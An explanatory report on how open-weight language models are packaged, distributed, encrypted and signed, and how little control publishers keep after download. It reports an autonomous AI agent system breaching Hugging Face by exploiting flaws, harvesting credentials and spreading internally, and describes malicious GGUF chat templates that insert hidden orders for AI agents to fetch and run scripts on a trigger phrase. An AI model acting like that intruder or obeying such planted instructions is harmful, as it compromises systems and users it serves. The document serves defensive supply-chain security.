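# Encrypting open-weight language models and controlling them after download

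## Background: model files, hubs and the meanings of control

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are available in readable form for anyone to run on their own computer. Well-known families include Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and Kimi. The publisher, which may be a company, university or individual, puts the model on a website as a set of ordinary files for others to download. A local user is someone who downloads the model and runs it on hardware they control.

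Encryption and digital signatures can protect these files in transit and on the user's disk. Whether the publisher or a government can keep any control over the model after that is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "control" means.

### Weights and their size

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. Its architecture determines which multiplications and additions it performs and in what order. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses in those calculations. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over a vast amount of text until the model predicts the next token well.

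For most open-weight models, the architecture is public and needs only a modest amount of code, so the weights are what a would-be user lacks. The code, the weights and a small file that maps text to tokens make up the whole model. Running it doesn't require an account with the publisher or a connection to a server.

The files are large, but their size is no great obstacle to copying. Publishers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits (2 bytes), so a model with about 32.8 billion parameters takes up about 65.6 GB. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 16.4 GB. Either version would fit on a 128 GB memory stick. Running the larger version takes a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) or several smaller ones, while the smaller version fits in the 24 GB of memory on a high-end gaming card.

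### What a model file contains

Many publishers now use a file format by the name of Safetensors. Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest website for model files, designed it to replace pickle, an older Python format that can run hidden code when a user opens the file. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, Hugging Face contributed the format to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the format's code, gives the layout:

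- The first 8 bytes hold a single whole number, N, which is the length of the header.
- The next N bytes are the header, in a plain-text notation (JSON) that a person can read. For each tensor, meaning each block of weights, the header gives a name, a number type, a shape and the positions where the block begins and ends.
- The rest of the file is the weights themselves, end to end and without gaps.

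The documentation's sample entry has the type F16 (16-bit numbers) and the shape 1 × 16 × 256, so it holds 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes. If this is the first tensor in the file, its data runs from position 0 to 8,192, and a program that needs only this tensor can go straight to those bytes. Engineers call this lazy loading. It matters most when several GPUs share a model, since each can then read just its own part. Hugging Face cut the time to load BLOOM, a large open model, on eight GPUs from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

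Nothing in this layout is secret or restricts use. A publisher could write licence terms in the header's free-form notes, but an ordinary loading program will open the file whatever the notes contain. Researchers have built encrypted variants. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, encrypts the weights but leaves the header readable so that lazy loading still works.

The other format a newcomer will meet is GGUF, which packs the weights and the descriptive data into one file for use with GGML, a lightweight library for running models. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF*, the format makes large models feasible on local devices because it supports many quantised number types. Quantising a model means rounding its weights so that each takes fewer bits, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Four bits can express only 16 values, so quantised files usually also store a scaling factor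 for each small group of weights, which makes a 4-bit file somewhat larger than the 16.4 GB worked out above.

Users can still train a model after it has been quantised. Hugging Face's software can expand a GGUF file back into 32-bit numbers, a form that ordinary training tools accept, though this does not restore the precision lost in rounding. The software can then train the model further and let the user convert the result back to GGUF.

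Anyone with the original weights can make a quantised copy and upload it, so a popular release soon exists as many different files. These files behave similarly but share almost no byte sequences, so any scheme that recognises a model by its exact bytes will miss most of them.

### From publisher to local user

A model hub is a website that stores and distributes model files. Hugging Face describes its hub as a collection of repositories, which are folders that keep a history of every change. A publisher creates a repository and uploads the weights, usually with a model card, a page that describes the model's uses and limitations. The hub's storage system, Xet, splits large files into chunks and avoids storing or sending the same chunk twice.

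Users can download a model with a single command. Hugging Face's *Downloading models* gives the command as "hf download" followed by the model's name, and also explains how to fetch a model from inside a program or copy the whole repository with Git, a standard tool for sharing code. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the download function keeps a copy on the user's disk, so later runs need not fetch the file again. Hugging Face also lets users mount a repository, which makes it look like a local folder but transfers only the bytes that a program reads. Even then, a program that loads the whole model reads all of the weights, so they all end up on the user's machine.

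The program then copies the weights from the disk into main memory or GPU memory. Hugging Face notes in its Safetensors documentation that no file format avoids this step. Once the weights are loaded, the user types a prompt and the computer calculates a response, a process called inference. The hub is not involved in inference, and the machine can be offline.

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models at home or at work, and found that members valued privacy, offline access and consistent model behavior. One member used language models in therapy and needed to keep patients' data on local hardware. Others liked paying once for hardware and then experimenting without paying for each use. Members also conceded that open models were generally less capable than proprietary ones, and that central computing was often more efficient for heavy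 work. These enthusiasts are not a representative sample of everyone who downloads a model, but a scheme that makes the model contact a server before each run would take away much of what they valued.

### The hub's scale and its pending sale

Hugging Face's place in this chain has made it valuable. On 3 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12,930,300,000. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported that the hub had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that more than 200,000 companies used it. Hugging Face's documentation has listed over 2 million models and 1.5 million datasets, but also 500,000 public datasets further down the same page, so the figures are best treated as orders of magnitude.

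The purchase has not closed and, as of 4 December, still needed regulatory clearance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Huang has promised that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and will not require Nvidia hardware.

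"Distribution point" fairly describes what the owner would get. A hub can decide which files it hosts and who can download them from it, but it cannot control the copies that users already have.

### Protecting data: states, aims and tools

Security engineers distinguish three states of data, and a model file passes through all of them. It is in transit while it moves over a network, from publisher to hub or from hub to user. It is at rest on the hub's storage and on the user's disk. It is in use when a program has loaded the weights into memory and is computing with them. Protection in one state does not carry over to the next, so knowing that a model "is encrypted" is of little use without knowing which state the encryption covers.

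Security measures also differ in what they protect. Confidentiality means only the intended people can read the data. Integrity means nobody has altered it unnoticed, and authenticity means it comes from its supposed source. The publisher of an open-weight model deliberately gives up the confidentiality of the weights. Integrity and authenticity matter as much as ever, because a user who downloads a famous model wants that model, not an altered file under the same name.

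Four cryptographic tools serve these aims:

- *Symmetric encryption* uses one secret key both to scramble data and to unscramble it. It is fast enough for very large files, but everyone who is to read the data must somehow get the key. AES-GCM is a common example.
- *Public-key cryptography* uses a pair of keys. The owner gives the public key to everyone and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the private key will decrypt it. Two computers that have never been in contact can use such methods to agree on a symmetric key.
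- A *hash* is a short value that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different file that has the same one.
- A *digital signature* is a value that someone makes from a file, or from its hash, with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key vouched for exactly those bytes. Ed25519 is a widely used method.

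Hashes and signatures do not hide a model file's contents, and a valid signature is no evidence that the model is safe or works well. Encryption keeps data from people who lack the key but does not restrict what key holders do with it. Zhu and colleagues' format encrypts the weights with a symmetric cipher and uses a signature to protect the header from tampering.

### Open-weight, gated and closed models

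*PRISM* (2024), a framework for making open models safer, classifies a model as open if end users can download its trained weights, and as closed if they can only reach it through an API, which lets their software send requests to someone else's server and receive the answers. In this sense, a model is open-weight if anyone can get its weights in readable form, even if the developer keeps the training data and training code private or the licence forbids many uses.

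A hub serves the files of a gated model only to users who accept conditions or receive approval. The model is still open-weight in practice if anyone can get the files by ticking a box, but not if the publisher approves only a few dozen laboratories, at least until one of them posts a copy elsewhere.

Two other cases mix open and closed elements. A publisher can put an encrypted file on a public hub, where anyone can download it but only people with the key can use it. Zhu and colleagues intend their format for this use. A model published this way is not open-weight, because the public cannot read the weights. A hospital or law firm can also download an open-weight model, train it further on confidential records and keep the result to itself, which makes the new model closed even though the original is open.

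### Five meanings of control

Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) identifies five properties that distinguish open foundation models from closed ones: more people have access, users can customise the model more deeply, they can adapt and run it locally, the developer cannot withdraw access, and the developer can do little to monitor use.

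Most of these are losses of control for the publisher, but of different kinds, so the list below names each kind of control separately. It differs from the list by Kapoor and colleagues in two ways. It has a separate entry for passing a model on, since licences and tracing are largely aimed at that. It also leaves out monitoring, which means knowing what happens rather than deciding it, although a publisher who sees nothing will have trouble enforcing anything.

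| Control over | The question | Closed model behind an API | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining | Who can get a readable copy of the weights? | The developer decides | Anyone who can reach a copy |
| Running | Who can use the model, and for what? | The developer can refuse an account or a request | Anyone with a copy and enough memory |
| Changing | Who can alter the weights? | The developer, which may sell limited customisation | Anyone with a copy and some computing power for training |
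| Passing on | Who can give the weights to others? | The developer decides | Anyone with a copy |
| Recall | Can anyone make every released copy unusable? | The developer can switch off the service | Nobody has a general means of doing so |

People can run a model without obtaining its files, since many companies host open-weight models on their own servers and sell access. If such a company refuses a customer, the customer can download the weights instead. People can also obtain a file but be unable to run it because they lack enough memory or a decryption key. A gate on a hub controls only who can download the files from that hub. If an approved user passes the files on, anyone who finds the new copy can bypass the gate.

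Control over changes to a model is especially important because publishers often rely on safeguards, which are measures that make a model refuse or fail at harmful tasks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that users of an open model can remove safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. They add that closed models have a similar problem when the developer lets customers fine-tune them. However, the developer of a closed model can inspect the customer's training data or stop offering the service.

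Recall is the most demanding item on the list. A publisher can stop downloads from a repository by deleting it, but copies in users' caches, on company servers and in other people's repositories remain. Kapoor and colleagues write that "little recourse exists" for a developer who wants to withdraw access once the weights are widely available. For a recall to work, each copy would have to depend on something the publisher can still withhold, and a plain file of numbers does not.

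## Encrypted connections and encrypted disks

On its way to the user, a model file crosses networks and sits on disks that belong to other people. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "s" in "https", protects it as it crosses the networks. When a program connects to the hub, the hub's server sends a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms that a public key belongs to the hub's domain name. The program checks the certificate, and the two sides then agree on a new symmetric key and encrypt everything they send each other. The owner of a café's wifi or an internet provider can still see which server the program contacts, when, and how much data flows, but they can't read the data. If they alter it, the program will detect the change and drop the connection.

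### One download, step by step

Hugging Face's downloads run on Xet, the chunk-based storage system introduced above. *XET* (Denis, 2026) describes the protocol in enough detail for others to write compatible software. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Denis wrote it as an individual, so it isn't a standard, and version 05 expires on 31 December 2026.

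According to Hugging Face's *Deduplication*, a 20 GB file consists of 312,500 chunks of about 64 KB each.

1. The program sends the hub the user's access token, a secret string tied to the user's account, and names the model and version it wants. If the user may read that repository, the hub returns a second token and the address of a storage server. According to Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization*, this second token expires after a set time and works only for that repository and version.
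2. The program shows the second token to the storage server, gives the file's hash and asks for a reconstruction plan.
3. The server returns an ordered list of chunk ranges and the containers, called xorbs, that hold them. A xorb holds up to 64 MB, so this file needs about 300. Without them, as *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* points out, a 1 GB file would take 16,000 separate requests.
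4. The plan also contains a link for each xorb. Each link carries a signature and an expiry time, typically minutes to hours away. According to Hugging Face's *Download Protocol*, it covers an exact set of byte ranges, and a request for any other bytes fails.
5. The program fetches those ranges, several at a time, often from a content delivery network (CDN), a company's set of servers that keep copies close to users.
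6. It decompresses the chunks, checks that each range has the expected length and joins them in order.

One of Hugging Face's sample plans takes chunks 1 to 3 from one xorb, then chunks 0 to 2 from another, then chunks 3 to 42 from the first again. Chunk 3 appears twice in the finished file but is downloaded only once.

Each credential grants narrower access than the one before it. The user's token gives access to everything it has permission for, the second token to one version of one repository, and a link to certain byte ranges for a short time. A link works without a token, so anyone who obtains one can use it until it expires.

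The length check in the last step catches a truncated download, but not a chunk that someone has replaced with another of the same length. Checking hashes would catch the replacement, and Denis recommends this "when possible" but doesn't require it. Even then, the user needs to get the correct hash from a trustworthy source, and a signature lets them verify that source.

### What encryption adds when the file is public

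Encrypting the transfer of a file that anyone can download may look pointless. The developers of Debian, a free operating system, faced the same question years ago, because Debian's software packages are public and already signed. Guardian Project's *Debian over HTTPS* (2021) lists the threats that remain on an unencrypted connection:

- Someone on the network can modify a package during the download.
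- The network can block a whole site or a single path on it.
- It can hold back one particular security update.
- Anyone who can see the traffic learns who is downloading what.
- A flaw in the program's own signature checks may let a forged package through.

All of these apply to model files too. With TLS, a network operator can still block all of Hugging Face but can't easily block just one model, because the model's name is inside the encrypted request. TLS also gives some protection if the user's software has a bug in its checks or makes none.

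Encrypting a model download also protects the user's access token, which Hugging Face explains can be used in place of a password. When a signed-in user downloads a public model, the token may well be the most valuable data sent over the connection. A thief who copied a token from an unencrypted request could read the owner's private repositories, or replace the files in them if the token allowed writing. Denis therefore requires programs to send tokens only over TLS.

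### What the size of a download gives away

TLS hides the content of a transfer but does little to hide its length. *Limitless HTTP in an HTTPS World* (2018) described inferring the size of an encrypted resource as "well known". On Debian's tracker, in *apt should use TLSv1.3 Record Padding to obscure file size metadata* (2021), a user pointed out that an attacker could index the sizes of all Debian packages and then identify most downloads by size. The user suggested adding dummy data to each transfer. Someone replied that this would not help, partly because the padding would be too small to hide the differences.

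An index of model sizes would be just as easy to build. Hugging Face's *CAS API Documentation* describes a request that returns a file's full size. An observer who sees 65.6 GB arrive from Hugging Face's servers could reasonably guess that it is a model with 32.8 billion 16-bit parameters. But fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so most fine-tuned versions are almost the same size as the original. The observer can therefore infer the family of models more reliably than the specific model.

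Chunk lengths could in principle narrow this down. Xet sets the boundaries between chunks according to the content, so each file has its own sequence of lengths. Some backup services try to prevent this kind of recognition by setting the boundaries with a secret derived from the user's key. *Chunking Attacks on File Backup Services using Content-Defined Chunking* (Alexeev, Percival and Zhang, 2025) describes an attack on one of these services, Tarsnap, that recovers the secret in a few hundred hours of processor time if the attacker can get the user to back up files the attacker has chosen.

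Xet has no such secret. Every program must use the same published table to place chunk boundaries so that identical data from different users produces identical chunks. Anyone can therefore work out the chunk lengths of any public model. But someone watching the network sees much less than a backup service does, because Xet sends many chunks in one response and Hugging Face's program can run up to 64 transfers at once. Alexeev and colleagues did not test model hubs, so we don't know how well their approach would work on Xet.

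Chunk reuse and caching make it even harder for an observer to estimate a file's full size from the traffic, because a program that already has some chunks on the local disk fetches only the rest, according to Socket's *hf-xet*. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* reports that the average download time fell from 51 minutes to 19 in a test on successive versions of a dataset. A user who mounts a repository and reads only part of a file also transfers less than the whole.

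Reusing chunks helps less with fine-tuned models than its promoters suggest. JFrog, which sells software for managing files inside companies, gives the example of a 50 GB model in which fine-tuning changes 2% of the weights, so only the changed chunks are transferred. That saves a lot if the changes are confined to a few blocks of weights. But a 64 KB chunk holds about 32,000 16-bit weights, so if the changed 2% were scattered evenly, every chunk would contain about 640 of them and the program would have to fetch the whole file again.

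People who use a hosted model leak information for longer than people who run one locally. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that, in experiments with ten language models, the size and timing of encrypted packets were enough to identify which model was answering. A local user exposes the choice of model during the download, but can then run it without sending any traffic.

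### Where the encrypted connection ends

TLS protects data as it travels between two computers, but whoever runs either computer can read it. A download from Hugging Face involves several such connections. A July 2026 answer in the forum thread *Download via Xet* lists nine server names from Hugging Face's documentation, covering the hub, storage servers and CDNs. The person asking was behind a corporate firewall that allowed only the hub's main address. Such a firewall may let through the small files that describe a model but block the weights.

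A CDN decrypts each request it receives, so its operator can see the user's network address and which bytes of which xorb the user wants. If the model is public, the operator can work out its name from the request. The CDN also keeps copies of the chunks, which need protection if the model is gated. Denis describes two ways to protect them. The CDN can check each user's credentials at every request and give all approved users the same stored copy, or it can rely on the signature in the link and store a separate copy for each signature. The first method is more efficient, and Denis recommends it for gated files, but the CDN must be able to check credentials.

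Many companies route employees' encrypted traffic through a proxy at the edge of their network, which decrypts it, inspects it and encrypts it again. To make this work, they install their own certificate on employees' computers. The proxy can read the access token and the name of the model. If the download program doesn't recognise the company's certificate, it stops with an error, as TLS should when an unknown party intercepts the connection. The safe fix is to add the certificate to the program's trusted list. Switching off certificate checks also removes the error, but it lets anyone on the network path impersonate the hub.

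A company can also run a caching proxy such as JFrog's, which downloads a model once and passes it on to employees. An observer outside the company's network then sees one download however many employees use the model, while the company can see who asked for it.

Unofficial mirrors are riskier, because TLS confirms only that the user has reached the domain in the address bar. A copy of the Hugging Face forum page *When I download model files they fail to complete* sits on an unrelated domain, where a browser would show a valid certificate. Its links to Hugging Face's documentation lead back to that same domain. The page also includes advice to supply an access token when a download fails. Nothing on it shows that the operator means harm, but a user who entered a token on such a site would be sending it to an unknown operator, even over an encrypted connection. A model file from a mirror needs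 checking against a hash or signature from another source.

### Encryption on disk

According to Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets*, the company encrypts all data in its storage buckets with AES-256, a standard symmetric cipher. Model repositories are a separate product, but the company says buckets use the same infrastructure, so the repositories are probably encrypted in a similar way.

This kind of encryption works without the customer noticing. Sitecore's *Encryption and cryptography* describes the usual arrangement, using Microsoft's cloud storage, which encrypts data before saving it and decrypts it "when accessed". Someone who steals a drive or buys a discarded one can't read the data. An intruder who logs in with a customer's token gets readable files, because the server decrypts them for any request it accepts. The provider controls the decryption, so it can also read the files, whether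 for its own purposes or under a court order.

Backup companies sometimes use "encrypted at rest" in a stronger sense, to mean that the customer encrypts the data before uploading it and keeps the key. Alexeev and colleagues point out that this conflicts with storing identical data only once, since well-encrypted data looks random and two customers' copies of the same file no longer match. Hugging Face saves storage by matching chunks across all its repositories, so it needs customers to upload data it can read.

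The matching slightly reduces privacy. A program uploading a file can check whether the hub already has a given chunk. Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* limits these checks to the first chunk of each file and about one in 1,024 of the rest. The server also scrambles the hashes it returns, so the program can recognise only chunks it already holds. Someone with a leaked copy of a private model could still learn that the same chunks exist somewhere on the hub, though not in whose repository. Denis suggests leaving highly sensitive data out of the index.

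On the user's computer, the cached copy of the model sits in an ordinary folder, according to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*. Windows, macOS and Linux can all encrypt the whole disk, which protects the files well if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off. Once the owner has unlocked the disk, the operating system decrypts files for every program with permission to open them. That includes the program that runs the model, a command that copies the model to a memory stick and any malware running under the owner's account. Disk encryption can't control what the intended recipient does with the model, because they must unlock the disk to use it.

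### A public, a gated and a private model

When a user downloads a public model, TLS protects them from altered files and stolen access tokens, and makes it harder for others to see which model they chose. Disk encryption on their laptop protects saved conversations more than the model. Neither keeps the weights secret, but the weights don't need to be secret because anyone can download them for free.

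With a gated model, TLS stops people on the network from bypassing the gate by copying the weights or an approved user's token in transit. Denis requires the storage server to check that the user has access to the file before giving out any links, even if some of the file's chunks also belong to public models. If an approved user then uploads the file somewhere else, TLS will protect that transfer too.

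A company that has fine-tuned a model on confidential records has the most to gain, because its weights are secret. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends encrypting such weights at rest and in transit, restricting who can reach them and storing them on secure servers rather than local devices. Hugging Face's *Network Security* lets paying organisations accept requests only from their own network addresses. The rule also covers access tokens, so a stolen token does not work from any other address. An employee who has permission to download the model can still take a copy, and the company still has to trust Hugging Face. It can avoid that trust by encrypting the file before uploading it, but it then loses chunk reuse and has to get the key to everyone who will run the model.

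## Checking that a download is what the publisher released

An encrypted connection (TLS) delivers an exact copy of whatever the server holds, even if the file is harmful. For example, in May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was among the most popular on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model card almost word for word. It also included a program that fetched data-stealing malware and ran it on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though someone may have inflated the figure to make the repository look trustworthy.

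Besides uploading files from an impostor account, an attacker can replace the files in the real repository by stealing the publisher's access token or taking over the hub's servers.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face described the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The attack started with a malicious dataset, which Hugging Face's systems processed automatically. The dataset exploited two flaws that let it run code, one in a dataset loader and the other in the handling of a configuration template. The code ran on a single processing machine. From there the intruder took control of the underlying server, collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud systems, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

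The intruder was an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face did not yet know which model it used, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported later that month that the models were OpenAI's. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July in Hugging Face's published timeline, and lists the internal network and the company's source-code system among the areas involved.

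The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. On 16 July the company was still working out whether the breach had affected customer or partner data. It reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted apps, and said it had verified that its own software packages were clean. The claim about packages is stronger, because finding no evidence of tampering doesn't establish that the models are unchanged. The company may well be right about the models, but users have to take its word for it. If publishers had signed their models, users could have checked their own copies.

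### A hash from the hub and a signature from the publisher

Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file, separate from the hashes its storage system uses to find chunks. Users can compare the displayed hash with the hash of their downloaded file to detect a damaged download or an altered copy from an unofficial mirror. But an intruder who can replace a file on Hugging Face can probably replace the displayed hash too.

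Signatures avoid this problem because the publisher keeps the private key off the hub. An intruder on the hub can alter the model or delete the signature, but can't produce a new signature that matches the publisher's public key. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), goes further and describes the risk of a compromised hub altering a model as "completely eliminated".

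That is true only for users who know that the model should have a signature and whose it should be. Otherwise the intruder can remove the signature, or sign the altered model with a different key, and many users won't notice. The intruder could also put back an old version with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid.

| What went wrong | Encrypted connection | Hash from the hub | Publisher's signature |
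|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the file on the network | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| An unofficial mirror serves an altered copy | No help | Detects it | Detects it |
| An intruder replaced the file on the hub | No help | No help if the intruder also replaced the hash | Detects it |
| An impostor uploaded a fake under a similar name | No help | No help | Detects it if the user checks for the real publisher's identity |
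| A thief stole the publisher's signing key | No help | Detects an altered mirror copy only | No help |
| The publisher released a harmful model | No help | No help | No help |

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has developed a common format for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its parts, and CoSAI explains the reasons for the design. A publisher signs a release in four steps:

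1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. With a separate hash for each file, the program can work on several at once, and a user who needs only some of the files can check just those.
2. It writes the hashes into a single list, the manifest, in a standard form.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key. One signature therefore covers the whole release, and nobody can combine the weights from one version with the configuration from another without breaking it.
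4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file next to the model. Engineers call this a detached signature. The model files stay exactly as they were, and the same method works for Safetensors, GGUF or any other format.

To verify the model, the user's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. CoSAI recommends doing this right after the download and ideally again just before loading, because something on the user's computer could change the files in between. A computer that can hash 2 GB per second would need only about 33 seconds for a 65.6 GB model.

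OMS leaves the choice of keys to the publisher. The simplest option is an ordinary key pair, but the publisher must then guard the private key for years, and users must get the public key from a source they trust. A company can also use certificates from its own certificate authority, which link each key to a name.

The third option is Sigstore, a free signing service that doesn't use long-lived keys. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties this identity to a new key. The program signs the manifest with the key and then discards it. Sigstore also records the signature in a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the log and the signing record together let any user check a signature. The log entry shows that the signature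 was made while the certificate was valid.

A publisher can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. Someone who has taken over the publisher's account can still sign a fake, but the signature will be publicly recorded.

The user has to know which identity to expect. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* have the user supply both the signer's identity and the identity provider. If the user copies these details from an impostor's model card, the impostor's model will pass the check.

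NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. To check a model, the user downloads it with its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs one command. NVIDIA's instructions get the certificate from the catalogue's servers. An intruder who controlled all of those servers could replace all three files, so it is safer to keep a certificate from an earlier download or get it another way. NVIDIA's example is Meta's Llama 3.1, and the certificate can show only that NVIDIA vouches for that copy, not that Meta does.

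### How common signing is

There appears to be no published count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face. The nearest measurement is older and covers signatures on commits, the changes publishers make to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined about 100,000 Hugging Face repositories active in 2023. About 1,240 of their 2.02 million commits that year (0.06%) were signed, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid. The researchers could not find out why the rest failed, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' public keys.

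The same researchers found signatures on 97.1% of files in Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires them, and on 1% or less in two other registries that don't. Convenient tools may help, but judging by these figures, few publishers will sign unless a hub requires it. NVIDIA's catalogue fits this pattern, since the company made signing part of its own publishing process. More recently, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) said that whole releases are rarely signed on open hubs, but gave no count.

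Signatures help only if someone checks them, and AI agents are doing more and more of the downloading. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested six AI models on installing research software. The models opened signatures or similar records in 16 of 2,114 trials and verified none. The study didn't cover model downloads, but there is little reason to expect the same assistants to be more careful with those. A download program that verifies signatures automatically would be more dependable.

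### What a valid signature leaves open

A model with a valid signature may still give bad medical advice, or its developer may have trained it to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

Publishers can also sign statements about a model, such as its score on a test or the data they trained it on. A signature shows who made a statement but doesn't prove that it's true. CoSAI responds that users can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. That works better against a large company with a reputation to lose than against an anonymous account that can start again under a new name.

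The signature also covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning* points out that publishers often sign the weights but leave out the templates and configuration files, which other people then modify. An attacker can change the model's behavior by editing these files, without touching the weights. Signing the whole release, as OMS allows, and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent this.

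### Malicious model files

Some model files run malicious code on the computer that loads them. The best-known risk is the older pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call functions on the user's computer. *Models Are Codes* (2024) lists data theft and ransomware among the possible results. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious pickle models that Hugging Face's scanners had failed to flag.

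Safetensors removes this danger from the weights file, because the loading program copies numbers into memory without running any instructions from the file. But a repository can still contain programs alongside the weights, as the fake OpenAI release did. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 JFrog found a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed to the attacker's code. The code ran if the user had switched on a setting that allows code from the repository to run. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

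GGUF files can also hide malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. The word "victims" in the title is too strong, since Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people and many downloaders may never have triggered the attack.

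The attacks in all five models used the chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. A GGUF file contains its own template, which can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. When a trigger phrase appeared, the templates in three of the models, all from one uploader, inserted a fake order for an AI agent to download and run a script. The other two models, from an uploader called Mir2k, also had a Windows trojan hidden after the last block of weights, where loading programs don't read. Mir2k later rewrote the templates so that the models' replies would include a request for users to run a command that unpacked the trojan.

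Safetensors would have blocked the hidden trojan, because its loader rejects files with extra bytes at the end. But the instructions could still have been hidden in a chat template, which Safetensors models also come with, usually in a separate file.

Five models in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, is a reassuring result, but a scan detects only the kinds of attack it looks for. Broad scans, on the other hand, can raise many false alarms. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), malware-detection rules matched something in 6.98% of the Hugging Face repositories examined, but 82.54% of the matches were for a 3D-drawing file format.

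Signatures would not have stopped Mir2k, who controlled the account and could have signed every version. A hash did help afterwards, when KIberblick used it to recognise one of the files on Ollama, another source of models, without downloading it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but that the file was still on Ollama, with 173 downloads.

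### A quantised copy of a signed model

Suppose a developer signs and releases a 65.6 GB model. A user whose graphics card has 24 GB of memory downloads a 4-bit GGUF copy that a stranger made. Its hash doesn't match anything in the developer's manifest, so the developer's signature doesn't cover the copy.

If someone other than the publisher uploaded the model, they may have named the original in the repository's metadata, but that entry is only their claim. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found such an entry for 29.6% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models, though many of the others may not derive from another model.

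The stranger could sign the copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, explain why that isn't enough. The new signature would show who made the file but not that it is a faithful copy of the signed weights, and someone who had added a backdoor could sign it just as easily. They propose that the person who makes the copy should sign a record of everything that went into it:

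- the hash of the full-precision weights;
- the recipe, meaning the number type used for each block of weights;
- the exact importance matrix, if there was one (a file of statistics about which weights matter most, made by running the model on sample text);
- the version of the conversion program, how someone compiled it and for what kind of processor;
- the tokenizer, chat template and other descriptive data.

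Anyone with the original weights can then repeat the conversion and check whether the result has the same hash. Most users won't want to, so Liu and Tsai suggest that independent volunteers do it and publish signed results in a transparency log. If the stranger first converted the developer's files to a full-precision GGUF file, someone must check that conversion as well. Liu and Tsai reproduced it exactly for the one model they tried.

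The details of the conversion program matter because processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in either one step or two, with slightly different rounding. The difference in rounding can change some of the scaling factors in a 4-bit file, which changes the file's hash. One compiler setting made the results identical on both types of computer that Liu and Tsai tested, with no measurable loss of quality.

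In August 2026, Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 had suitable files. None recorded enough information for an outsider to follow the full procedure, though 148 lacked only a record of the program and its settings.

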